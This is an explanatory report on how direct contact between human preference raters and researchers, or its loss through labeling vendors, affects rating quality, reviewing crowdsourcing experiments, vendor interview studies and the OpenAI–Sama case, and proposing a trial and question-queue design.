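Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for research studies, built a preference dataset with hardly any contact between researchers and raters. In a guide to the project, Petrova lists limited communication and the lack of onboarding among its limitations. About 400 people wrote answers to 1,000 questions on social situations, such as how to approach someone who is upset. A different group compared the answers in pairs, and each pair received three ratings.

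The guidelines listed seven qualities for these raters to look for, including honesty, empathy and neutral language, and allowed strength in some to make up for weakness in another. A rater comparing a kind but evasive answer with an honest but blunt one might well want to ask how much weakness in one quality the others could offset.

The project dealt with disagreement by averaging the raters' scores. Raters used a scale from 1 to 8, on which 1 to 4 favored Response A and 5 to 8 favored Response B. If one rater gave a 1 and the others gave a 5 and a 6, the average was 4 and Response A won, although two of the three people had preferred B. The final dataset lists one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, so a developer using it would not see that the raters had disagreed.

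Other projects have allowed questions only at the start. The vendor-hired participants in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* could ask about the task during a training phase, before giving their own opinions. Petrova thinks onboarding for each task could significantly improve response quality on Prolific. The guide gives no agreement figure, so there is no baseline for measuring any improvement. A second group of raters could have provided one by judging the same pairs after a training session.

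## Does contact raise agreement? Controlled experiments

An experiment can come closer to isolating the effect of a chat room than a comparison of published projects can, because researchers divide similar workers into groups and change only the contact each group has. The experiments below mostly used crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. None asked for preferences between AI outputs, so the results apply only partly to preference rating.

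### Linguists in a Slack channel

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of a chat channel in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* Their workers read a short text and wrote three statements about it, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. For the text "Jenny loves all animals", "Jenny loves cats" is definitely correct and "Jenny hates dogs" is definitely incorrect. Developers use these pairs of text and statement to train and test models on what follows from a sentence. The researchers wanted pairs that a model could not solve by a shortcut, such as associating certain words with incorrect statements.

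After a writing test, the researchers divided 121 people into three groups of similar ability. The assignment was not fully random, because three people had asked not to join a chat forum and had to be placed in a group without one. In the end, 99 people took part.

- The baseline group (37 people) had ordinary instructions and no help from experts.
- The email group (30 people) also received new constraints every week. Linguists on the research team studied the latest sentences, banned overused words and set optional challenges, such as writing a statement that shared no content words with the text. Workers earned 5 to 10 cents for each challenge they attempted. The linguists contacted anyone who often got the challenges wrong.
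- The Slack group (32 people) had the same constraints and could also question the linguists on Slack. Workers mostly asked whether a certain strategy counted as meeting a challenge, which is much like a preference rater's question about an unclear case. The researchers paid bonuses for taking part in the chat.

Each group wrote 3,500 pairs a week for five weeks, or 17,500 in total. After each round, workers checked 500 of their own group's pairs, with four people labeling each one. The validation rate in the table shows how often they confirmed the writer's label.

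| | Baseline | Email | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Validation rate | 93.7% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Examples with an attempted challenge | – | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| Accuracy of a model trained on other data | 87% | 82% | 84% |
| Cost per pair, including experts' time | $0.378 | $0.496 | $0.599 |

The linguists' constraints made the pairs harder for models, as the researchers had hoped, and probably harder for people to check. Adding a Slack chat left agreement almost unchanged, and Parrish and colleagues concluded that the chat had no measurable effect on the dataset.

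The Slack group's validation rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than the email group's. If the rates cover all 2,500 checked pairs in each group, that gap is just under twice its standard error. The true uncertainty is larger because only about 30 people wrote each set. The Slack group also attempted fewer challenges, so its pairs may have been easier to check.

One result in the chat's favor is that Slack workers met the constraints more accurately than the email group in the last two rounds. The researchers suggest that the Slack workers had become more selective about when to attempt a challenge. Being able to ask what counts as meeting a constraint could explain why they made fewer attempts and succeeded more often. But unlike these writers, who could skip a challenge they didn't understand, preference raters usually have to judge whatever they are shown. Other workers in the same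 group also apparently checked whether a sentence met its constraint, so a lenient reading that spread through the chat would also have raised the score.

The number of workers active on Slack fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth, and the number of messages fell from about 215 to 162. The researchers thought workers might have needed less help as they became familiar with the task. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since those who kept using the channel talked about as much as before, with about ten messages per active worker in the fourth round compared with nine in the first. With only half the group active, any benefit to those who used the chat would have had a smaller effect on the group's average.

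#### What the experiment compared

The email group received the same weekly constraints as the Slack group, and the linguists answered its questions and corrected its mistakes by email. The experiment therefore compares chat with email and written updates, and it cannot show what would have happened if workers had received no answers.

The baseline group had almost no contact with experts and the highest agreement. This is poor evidence against contact because the group's task was easier. Each group also checked its own sentences, so the three agreement figures are for different items. The figures measure agreement among workers rather than with the linguists.

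Workers did seem to enjoy having experts involved. About 85% of the email group and 88% of the Slack group found the task more enjoyable than typical work on Mechanical Turk, compared with 68% of the baseline group. Some workers in the Slack group said they liked the extra communication, but the chat added little to these ratings.

#### What the chat cost

Analyzing the data and updating the constraints took 10 to 12 hours of expert time a week, compared with about one hour for monitoring the baseline group. Chat on Slack added another 8 to 10 hours. Parrish and colleagues valued this time at $40 an hour, which made each pair 31.2% more expensive than in the baseline group, or 58.5% more expensive with chat.

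The total cost for 17,500 pairs comes to about $6,600 for the baseline group, $8,700 for the email group and $10,500 for the Slack group. The chat cost about $1,800 more than email alone, which matches nine hours of a linguist's time a week for five weeks at $40 an hour, or about three minutes per message in the channel.

The same money would have paid an extra 10 cents for every pair the group wrote. That might have been a better use of it, since more than half of the workers in the two groups with constraints said they would have completed more challenges for higher pay.

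Chat looks expensive here partly because the pairs were cheap. Even at $300 an hour, 45 hours of a researcher's time would add less than 3% to the $500,000 contract Lambert describes. A project of that size would probably have more raters and questions, but the main difficulty would be finding researchers with time to answer them.

### Feedback without conversation

Researchers can also correct workers without talking to them. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers wrote multiple-choice questions about a passage of text. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group only wrote questions, and another also explained each one. The other two took a tutorial and did three practice rounds with feedback after each, and the weaker writers had to leave at every stage.

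In the expert group, three researchers graded at least four questions from each worker per round, using fixed criteria. This took about 30 minutes of expert time per worker. In the peer group, researchers graded the first practice round, and then the best workers took over the grading.

A separate set of workers answered questions from all four groups, shuffled together. Their chance-corrected agreement on the right answer was lowest, at 0.67, for questions from the group that received expert feedback. It was 0.71 for the peer group, 0.77 for the group that wrote explanations and 0.81 for the group that only wrote questions.

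That was partly a sign of success, because the researchers had asked for difficult questions. Even among questions that everyone agreed on, people outscored the language model RoBERTa by 13.9 points on the expert group's questions and by 7.0 points on questions from the group with no help. A preference project that judged its feedback by agreement alone could make the same mistake if the outputs became harder to compare.

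The experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of selection, because only a fifth of the workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round, and they may already have been the best writers.

The study does offer some evidence about who should give the feedback. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.65 among the researchers' grades but only 0.33 among the promoted workers' grades. The peer group's questions became harder mainly between the first and second practice rounds, after the only practice feedback that group received from researchers. Nangia and colleagues also put the cost of peer grading higher, at about $5 a question compared with $4.23 in the expert group, including the experts' time.

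#### An expert or a checklist

A much earlier experiment suggests that some of the benefit of feedback comes from making the criteria explicit. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, had crowdworkers write reviews of six products they owned. For one group, an expert assessed each review with a checklist of ten qualities and a score, and could add comments. Workers saw this assessment one review later. Another group used the same checklist to assess their own reviews, and a third received no feedback.

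The expert also scored the reviews from 1 to 9 without knowing which group they came from. The average was 5.69 with no feedback, 6.01 with expert feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. Both kinds of assessment beat no feedback, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Workers put in more effort after expert feedback, revising 56.5% of their reviews, compared with 24.8% after self-assessment.

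These results are fragile because the analysis covers only 105 of the 207 people who submitted reviews. The researchers excluded people who plagiarized, dropped out early or took breaks that disrupted the assessments. This left 49 of 67 people in the group without feedback, 36 of 73 in the expert group and only 20 of 67 in the self-assessment group. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that weaker workers may have left once they realized someone would assess them. When other crowdworkers scored the reviews, the scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

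If the result holds, a project could get part of the benefit of contact by turning its guidelines into a checklist of questions that raters ask themselves before choosing. The expert in this study spent about 60 hours on assessments in a week, whereas a checklist takes researchers' time only once, though it won't cover questions they did not foresee.

### Does a discussion help with the next case?

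In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) tested whether discussion improves the answers people discuss and, separately, whether it improves their later answers. Workers identified dogs as huskies or malamutes, read license plates and transcribed short recordings. Some did the first four tasks alone. Others discussed the first two with a partner and did the next two alone. In a discussion, partners first answered independently, then talked in a chat room for up to two minutes and could change their answers.

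Discussion reduced errors on all three kinds of task. When people worked on the dog photographs alone, the majority was wrong on about 20% of them, however many people voted. After discussion, the majority was wrong on about 10%. Paired workers also spent a little longer on their independent answers, perhaps because they knew a partner would see them, but most of the improvement came after they had talked.

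The benefit disappeared when workers did the next two tasks alone. Those who had just discussed two photographs or recordings did no better than people who had not discussed any.

Ho and Yin then tested what might make the lesson last. In a new task, workers decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as protein. The researchers varied whether the later tasks covered the same topic as the ones workers had discussed, and whether workers read an expert's explanation after their discussion.

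| Workers | Later tasks on the same topic | Expert explanation | Better on later tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | Yes | No | No |
| 432 | No | Yes | No |
| 334 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One example shows why talking was not enough. Two workers might agree that pancakes with peanut butter contain more protein than pancakes with banana, but this would not tell them whether peanut butter has more protein than cream cheese. The expert explained that nuts and nut butters are good sources of protein, a general rule that workers could apply to another meal.

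In a final experiment with 494 people, everyone read the expert's explanations for the first two tasks, but only half discussed those tasks beforehand. On the next two tasks, people who had discussed the first two made errors 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.7% for those who had only read the explanations. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that discussion helped, so the lasting improvement seems to have come from the expert.

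The expert had written these explanations in advance, so they were more like FAQ entries than answers in a chat. The result supports OpenAI's 2020 practice of giving raters the reason for a choice as well as the choice. A chat room is useful for finding out which rules raters need, but raters may learn as much from reading the rule afterward as from taking part in the conversation.

But the discussions lasted only a few minutes, and Ho and Yin warn that people might learn more over a longer period. OpenAI's raters could talk to researchers for months.

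#### Which disagreements people can settle

Tang, Ho and Yin (2019), in *Leveraging peer communication to enhance crowdsourcing*, also found that discussion improved work on three types of task. They point out that two people's answers are no longer independent after they talk, which is a drawback when combining several people's answers. Their method for deciding when to allow a discussion accounts for both this drawback and the extra cost.

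Longer exchanges may help with misunderstandings that take time to notice. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which workers argue about a difficult item over several turns. On a word-association task, the system raised individual accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. A question queue that allows only one written reply could miss such misunderstandings.

Discussion does not settle every disagreement. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) gave crowdworkers two kinds of text to classify. Some judged whether a product review was sarcastic, which is partly a matter of opinion. Others used an official definition to judge whether a sentence stated that someone had lived or died in a certain place. Groups of three who disagreed discussed the case in writing, then each person reconsidered their answer alone.

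The researchers compared this arrangement with two alternatives. In one, workers saw each other's votes but could not talk. In the other, they only reread the text. On 25 sentences with known answers, accuracy improved only when people talked. The groups were very uneven in size, with 316 people assigned to discussion and 26 and 24 to the alternatives. Workers in the discussion groups could also earn a bonus if everyone chose the correct answer, which gave them a reason to agree.

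Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, contradictory evidence or a fuzzy definition. A researcher could settle a dispute about a fuzzy definition by deciding what the term should mean, which raters have no authority to do. This is a reason to bring researchers into the chat room instead of leaving raters to talk among themselves.

### When people don't ask

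People who are offered contact do not always use it. One example is the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests of search technology. Teams searched a large collection for documents relevant to a request, and a person called the Topic Authority decided what counted as relevant, much as a researcher decides what counts as a better answer.

The TREC Legal Track's *Interactive Task Guidelines* allowed each team to request up to ten hours of the Topic Authority's time per topic, at any stage. A team could also appeal to the Topic Authority if it thought a document's assessment was wrong. The seven Topic Authorities in 2009 reported that very few teams used much of their allotted time. Many were surprised by how little contact they had, as their predecessors had been in 2008.

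The teams chose how much to ask, so their results could not show whether asking helped. A well-organized team might both ask more questions and search better. A preference project would have the same problem if it compared raters who asked many questions with raters who asked few.

### A trial that would settle the question

A developer could test direct contact by recruiting raters from one pool and randomly assigning them to work with or without a chat room shared with the researchers. Both groups would have the same guidelines, training and pay, and would then judge the same new comparisons, which nobody had discussed. The researchers would record their own choices on these comparisons before the trial began. Otherwise, the raters' questions might change the researchers' minds, and agreement could rise because the researchers had moved toward the raters.

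A third group should receive the researchers' answers in writing every week but have no chat room. If this group did as well as the chat group, the benefit would come from the answers, and the developer could send them in writing, which is cheaper. A group that received no answers would supply the comparison missing from Parrish and colleagues' experiment.

#### How many comparisons and raters it needs

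Suppose chat raises researcher–rater agreement from 73% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.77 × 0.23 + 0.73 × 0.27) / 0.04² = 1,830 comparisons

A standard correction for counting whole answers raises this to about 1,900. The formula treats every comparison as independent, but some raters are consistently better than others, so 100 comparisons from one person tell us less than one comparison from each of 100 people. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number of comparisons by

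1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of comparisons per rater and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between raters. The table assumes that each rater judges 100 comparisons.

| Typical gap between a rater's agreement rate and the average | Comparisons per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 19 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 28 |
| 6 points | 5,500 | 55 |

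With a typical gap of six points, a trial would need at least about 36 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect, no matter how many comparisons each rater made. OpenAI's projects of 2020 and 2022 had roughly 40 raters each, so a trial that split either project's raters in two would have had about 20 per group, too few to detect the effect reliably under this assumption. Large vendor projects such as NVIDIA's, with thousands of raters, are better placed to run the trial.

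The trial could be smaller if all the raters judged some comparisons before the chat room opened. The researchers could then measure how much each rater improved, so differences in skill between raters would affect the result much less.

The researchers could also test more of the cases where contact should matter. If the guidelines are unclear for a fifth of comparisons and chat helps only with those, a four-point rise in overall agreement means a 20-point rise on the unclear ones. Detecting an increase from 50% to 70% takes about 100 comparisons per group, before allowing for differences between raters. The researchers would have to choose the unclear cases in advance, and they would still need some ordinary comparisons to measure chat's overall effect.

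#### One chat room is not enough

Everyone in a chat room sees the same answers, so if a researcher gives a confusing answer about the tenant's "two weeks", every rater in the room may make the same mistake. A trial with a single room could therefore measure one researcher's skill at answering questions. Using several rooms with different researchers, and treating each room as a unit in the analysis, would be better but would require more raters than the table shows. The raters assigned to work without chat would also need to stay out of the rooms, which may be difficult if they already know each other from online forums.

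Raters in the chat groups should be free to ignore the chat, as they would be in a real project. The main comparison should include everyone who had access, whether or not they asked anything. If the researchers counted only the people who used the chat, they would be comparing the keenest raters in one group with all the raters in the other.

Finally, the developer should train a separate reward model on each group's ratings and test how well each one predicts the researchers' choices on new comparisons, because higher agreement does not always produce a better model. Parrish and colleagues found no evidence that either form of expert involvement produced models that did better on data from other sources.

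## What is lost when a vendor sits between raters and researchers

A vendor's staff can answer many of the raters' questions from the guidelines, which saves researchers' time. But when the guidelines don't settle a case, only the researchers know what they want, so the question has to reach them and their answer has to get back to the raters.

Evidence of what happens between raters and researchers comes mostly from interviews at firms that label images and text, which is different work from preference rating. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli and colleagues, 2020) is based on 24 interviews, most of them at labeling firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada carried out 55 interviews and collected 210 instruction documents from three online platforms with workers in Venezuela and an Argentine firm they call Alamo. For *Whose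 AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labeled images for self-driving cars, along with 10 industry experts and 12 people who order labeled data.

Alamo is almost certainly the Buenos Aires firm in the 2020 study, because several interviewees have the same code names in both. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence about such firms. None of the three studies compared label quality with and without a direct channel.

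### From the rater to the researcher and back

A reviewer at the Buenos Aires firm told Miceli and colleagues how annotators' questions are usually handled. Annotators ask her first, and she takes any question she can't resolve to the team leader. If the leader can't answer it either, they ask the quality department. The last resort is a contact person at the client, who the reviewer assumed had their own hierarchy to consult.

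In an invented example, a rater whose questions go through the vendor is comparing the two summaries of the tenant's post. Summary A repeats the tenant's "two weeks", while B changes it to "four weeks" to fit her dates. The researchers would want A, but the guidelines don't cover the case.

| Who passes it on | Message | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Rater to reviewer | "The post says two weeks but its dates give four. Is B fixing a mistake or adding something? I lean toward A, because a summary should report what the writer said." She attaches a screenshot. | Nothing |
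| Reviewer to project manager | "What should raters do about wrong dates?" | The example and the rater's reasoning |
| Project manager to account lead | "Raters would like guidance on factual errors." | That the error is in the post, and that four reviewers have asked about it |
| Account lead to researcher | "How serious are factual errors in a summary?" | Any sign that the guidelines have a gap |
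| Researcher to account lead | "Very serious, because people will rely on the summary without reading the post." | Nothing |
| Account lead to raters, through the manager and reviewers | "Penalize factual errors heavily." | The reason for the answer |

The rater now chooses B because "two weeks" is a factual error. Nobody in the chain was careless, and the researcher gave a sensible answer to the question they received.

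Losing the reason also makes the answer harder to apply to other cases, as Ho and Yin's experiments suggest.

The question passes through four handoffs on the way up, and the answer passes through four more on the way down. If each handoff preserves a given detail 90% of the time, the detail has a 43% chance of surviving the round trip (0.9⁸). Forwarding the rater's original message with the screenshot would avoid most of this loss, even if the message still passed through every person in the chain.

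Some chains are longer. According to Miceli and colleagues, labeling firms that lack staff for a large project sometimes pass part of it to another firm. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes small companies in Madagascar, some of them semi-informal, that hire workers to fulfill contracts for French start-ups. *The problem with annotation*, by Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, describes complex multinational subcontracting networks in the same trade. One extra company with a single manager would add a handoff in each direction and lower the detail's chance of surviving to 35%.

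### The cost of a slow answer

A slow answer does damage even if the rater's question reaches the researchers intact. In another invented example, fifty raters each make six comparisons an hour, and 5% of the comparisons involve the same ambiguity, so 15 of the 300 ratings produced each hour are affected. If the answer takes three eight-hour days, 360 of the 7,200 ratings are affected. An answer within an hour would limit that to 15, and one after a working day, roughly what the Peking University team's vendor achieved, to 120.

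The vendor may not notice how common the problem is. After the first day, about 46 of the 50 raters will have met the ambiguity at least once. If one in five of them asks about it, there will be about nine questions. Indian labeling firms typically have one quality analyst for every four or five annotators, according to Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan. With ten analysts, each would hear the question about once and could easily take it for one person's misunderstanding. In a shared chat room or question queue, all nine questions would appear together.

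If half of the analysts tell raters to choose A and half tell them to choose B, the raters will disagree and the researchers may notice. If all ten say B, inter-rater agreement on these comparisons will be perfect and all 360 ratings will be wrong. A spot check might not reveal the problem either, because if the researchers agreed with all the remaining ratings, they would agree with 95% of the batch, which would pass the 90% mark used at Peking University.

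Correcting the ratings later takes a long time unless somebody has marked the affected items. At ten minutes each, raters could redo the 360 affected comparisons in 60 hours, but reviewing all 7,200 to find them could take up to 1,200 hours.

### Quality checks that researchers cannot see

Labeling firms do much of their checking before the client sees anything. At the Indian firms, analysts checked every label and sent mistakes back to the annotators. A senior analyst then checked a sample, and a project manager did a final check. The work was usually about 98% accurate when it left the firm, though presumably by the firm's own reading of the guidelines.

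When a vendor fixes a badly drawn box around a pedestrian, the client needs only the corrected version, but a change to a preference rating may itself be informative. If a rater picks Summary A and a reviewer changes the choice to B, their disagreement suggests that the guidelines are unclear. A researcher who receives only "B" has no reason to look at the comparison again.

Researchers may get little information back from a vendor. In OpenAI's 2019 project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Scale AI's software returned only the number of the chosen output for each item. It didn't show whether the rater had hesitated or whether someone at Scale had corrected an earlier choice. The researchers did know the outline of Scale's quality process, and they saw some disagreement on the items they sent to several raters.

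The people who ordered data in Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan's study knew little about who the annotators were, how the firm had trained them or how they worked. One company regularly hid test items among ordinary tasks to find struggling annotators. Such tests can identify a rater whose answers differ from the researchers', but they don't show whether the rater was careless or had found a case the guidelines didn't cover.

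Outsiders know even less about the collection of preference data, which Lambert calls one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, nobody had released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy. This lack of access helps explain why there are many interviews about vendors but few measurements of how their management affects the ratings.

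### Secrecy about the client and the purpose

Raters can sometimes resolve an unclear case if they know what the data is for. Suppose they are judging summaries of a post by a tenant whose dates don't match. A summary that helps readers decide whether to open the post should probably repeat what she said, but one for a lawyer who will advise her should at least mention the mismatch.

Labeling firms often can't tell their workers what their labels are for. At a firm in Sofia, a worker called Ali briefed the annotators who labeled photographs of damaged cars, reviewed their work, and ran the Slack channel where they asked questions, but he did not know what the client was building. Even the firm's founder was unsure, though she thought it was probably an app for reporting damage to insurers. Ali could explain how to outline a dent, but he could not have worked out from the client's purpose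 whether a faint scratch was worth including.

Ali felt that the client's instructions usually contained all he needed, and most annotators in the study found the labels self-evident. The labels may have been self-evident for car parts, but the same firm also had annotators sort faces by age, sex and ethnicity. Ali considered that project especially easy because nobody had asked him a question about it. The researcher who visited the firm found the categories hard to apply, so the absence of questions may have meant that annotators were guessing without realizing it.

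Confidentiality agreements can also limit what a manager may tell workers. For one project, Alamo asked workers to photograph their own and their relatives' identity documents so that an e-commerce company could train a model to detect fakes. Many workers were uneasy. A manager told Miceli and Posada that Alamo had signed a confidentiality agreement, so managers had to reassure workers without revealing too much about the client's idea.

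Clients have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting an unreleased product. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) lists specific confidentiality requirements among the reasons foreign clients use Malagasy companies with offices instead of people working from home. But secrecy can make it hard to find out even who works for whom. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) relied partly on records that workers obtained by exercising their data rights.

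A developer can keep its name secret and still tell raters what their data is for. Katya, the Mercor worker who knew the developer only as "the client", could have learned this without learning whose model the data would train.

### Commercial reasons to keep a problem quiet

A vendor wants to look competent to its client, and unresolved questions can look like failures. The pressure to look competent is strongest when the vendor is competing for a contract. One large company gave several labeling firms the same trial task, classifying vehicles in video from a gas station, and planned to hire the firm that did best. The team at the Buenos Aires firm had to invent its own categories and worried about what the company expected. A quality analyst told Miceli and colleagues that the team tried to guess what the client would value most. The client may have wanted to see how the firms coped without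 guidance, but guessing is a bad habit to bring to a project where the client has a definite standard.

Some of the Indian firms skipped the training before a project to finish sooner and impress the client. Annotators who joined partway through learned by watching a colleague work. A new rater who learns this way also picks up any mistakes the colleague makes.

The client may be just as reluctant to hear about problems. An intern at the Sofia firm, discussing ethical questions about race and gender labels, thought clients would rather hire a firm that "doesn't ask too many questions." According to one of Alamo's quality analysts, the company sent clients a monthly report on the work, including the problems it had encountered. Some clients used these reports, while others insisted on receiving them but never looked at them.

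A monthly report is also slow. In the invented example with fifty raters, a month with twenty working days would produce 2,400 affected ratings.

Alamo kept a record of the changes clients made to their instructions, partly to protect itself if a client later complained. Such a record helps a vendor show that it followed instructions, but it would be more useful to the researchers if it also listed raters' questions and the managers' answers.

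Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan describe feedback that changed nothing. Annotators had labeled grass beside a road, and the client rejected the work because they had not separated dry grass from gravel, which the original guidelines did not require. One annotator pointed out that the two were hard to tell apart in some images. He also said the distinction was pointless where a fence stood between the road and the grass, since a car would not drive there, but his superiors dismissed his objections as laziness.

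The annotator may have been wrong, because the client could have had another use for the labels. But nobody gave him a reason, so he learned only to separate grass from gravel. Annotators' feedback rarely had any effect in this study, though one annotator got a magnifying-glass icon added to a client's labeling tool. A suggestion like that is easy to adopt because it doesn't challenge the client's idea of a correct label.

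### Why raters may not ask

Many raters work to a quota, and asking a question takes time without adding to their count of finished items, even if the answer improves hundreds of other people's labels. The Indian firms set daily targets and often raised them once most people could meet them. One annotator's target rose from 30 images to 65. Correcting work that an analyst had sent back did not count toward the new day's target, so annotators had to do it on top of that target. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) is a field study of how Indian labeling operations count work.

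Workers on online platforms had more to lose. Miceli and Posada quote instructions warning that people who gave poor answers would be "banned and not paid." The platforms paid workers only after they had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and anyone banned before then lost the money. One worker with diabetes bought her insulin with these earnings, her only income. Someone in her position has good reason to give the answer she thinks the client wants and avoid drawing attention to herself.

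These platforms also gave workers no way to send feedback to the client. Workers instead asked each other for help in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, where they also warned about faulty tasks that would mark correct answers as wrong. Some wrote guides in Spanish, because two of the platforms gave instructions only in English and the third used poor automatic translations. Miceli and Posada recruited most of their Venezuelan interviewees through such groups, so workers in general may help each other less than these did.

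The guides probably prevented many mistakes, but a misinterpretation of the English instructions in one guide would spread to everyone who followed it. Researchers could learn a lot by asking to read the guides, as long as workers don't fear punishment for sharing them.

Workers employed by a firm have less of this fear, but their questions are no more likely to reach clients. Alamo paid its workers a regular salary and gave them managers who answered questions. Yet Miceli and Posada found that workers' concerns "hardly ever reach requesters" (the clients). They also describe reviewers and team leaders contacting clients to clear up inconsistencies, so some questions did get through, presumably those that managers considered important.

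### OpenAI and Sama

The best-known case of trouble between an AI developer and a labeling vendor involved labeling harmful content, not rating preferences. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, describes the case using hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama in late 2021, and about three dozen workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could train a model to detect them.

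In early March 2022, a labeler was reading a sexual story in which a character's consent was ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document that recorded her question contained no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment on it.

The Sama worker apparently had a way to put a question to the researchers, so this is not a simple case of a vendor blocking contact. The researchers may have answered elsewhere. They may also have seen little point in replying, because Sama had decided in February to end its work for OpenAI and delivered the last batch of labels in March. If they did not answer, the case shows that a direct channel is useless when nobody is responsible for checking it.

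The workers' quotas could also have discouraged questions. Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which at the high end leaves just over two minutes for each. Sama put the figure at 70, which leaves almost eight minutes. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. Whatever the true quota was, the researchers may not have known how little time workers had to think about a difficult passage.

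A more serious failure occurred in a separate project. In February 2022, Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI and delivered a sample of 1,400, some of them illegal under US law. The companies gave different accounts of how this happened:

- Sama said its agreement with OpenAI had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories after the work had begun. It also blamed its own staff for not vetting the request properly, and dismissed some of them.
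- OpenAI said it had never meant to collect images in the most serious category, child sexual abuse. It called the episode a "miscommunication" and said it had not opened the images in question.

Perrigo does not reproduce the instructions, so readers cannot tell which account is more accurate. On either account, the failure occurred between OpenAI and its contacts at Sama, rather than between raters and their managers. Sama said its East Africa team immediately raised concerns with executives, and that it then stopped the project and canceled its other work for OpenAI. Four employees said their managers instead attributed the cancellation to a critical TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook.

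A direct channel for raters might not have prevented this failure. The companies would have had a better chance of preventing it if they had required a named person at each company to check new instructions against the contract before work began.

### Keeping a direct channel while using a vendor

A developer can leave hiring, pay and support to a vendor while its own researchers answer raters' questions about the task, as OpenAI did in its 2022 instruction project. Only 2 of the 12 data buyers in Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan's study considered contact with annotators unnecessary, yet only one of the buyers' companies regularly told annotators how their work had improved its model.

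For a large group of raters, a shared question queue is probably easier to run than a chat room, because nobody has to be online at the same time. Each entry should preserve what the invented chain lost:

- the prompt and outputs that raised the question
- the rater's own reading of the case
- the number of raters who have met the same problem
- the researcher's answer, with the reason for it
- the date of the answer, so that the vendor can find and redo earlier ratings

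A button in the rating tool for marking a comparison as unclear would supply most of this automatically. The rater could keep working, and the vendor could later find the marked items without reviewing the whole batch. The Indian annotators had to report most problems in separate messaging software, often with a screenshot.

The vendor's managers would still have plenty to do. At the Sofia firm, the founder explained the client's instructions in English and Ali translated them into Arabic for annotators who needed it. An English-language chat with researchers would have been little use to those annotators without him. Managers can also group similar questions and answer the ones the guidelines already cover. They should post these answers in the same queue, where a researcher can correct them.

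Alamo's largest client used another mixed arrangement. The client wrote its instructions together with Alamo's project managers and team leaders, who then answered the workers' questions. Managers who helped write a rule are more likely to know the reason for it. The client also spent considerable time and money training the workers for each project. But the two companies had worked together for about four years, and a developer buying six weeks of ratings might not find the same effort worthwhile.

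An easier step is for a researcher to attend the vendor's briefings. Alamo held meetings before new projects to make sure everyone interpreted the instructions the same way. Without the client present, the team could agree on the wrong interpretation. If a researcher brought ten difficult comparisons and asked everyone to judge them before any discussion, an hour might be enough to reveal a shared mistake.

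Raters also need to know that they won't be penalized for asking questions. The vendor could promise that questions and marked items will not lower anyone's accuracy score, and allow time for them within the daily target. It could also remove names before researchers see the queue. The developer should settle these terms before signing the contract, because developers and vendors usually agree on detailed guidelines only afterward, when the developer has less power to change how the vendor works.
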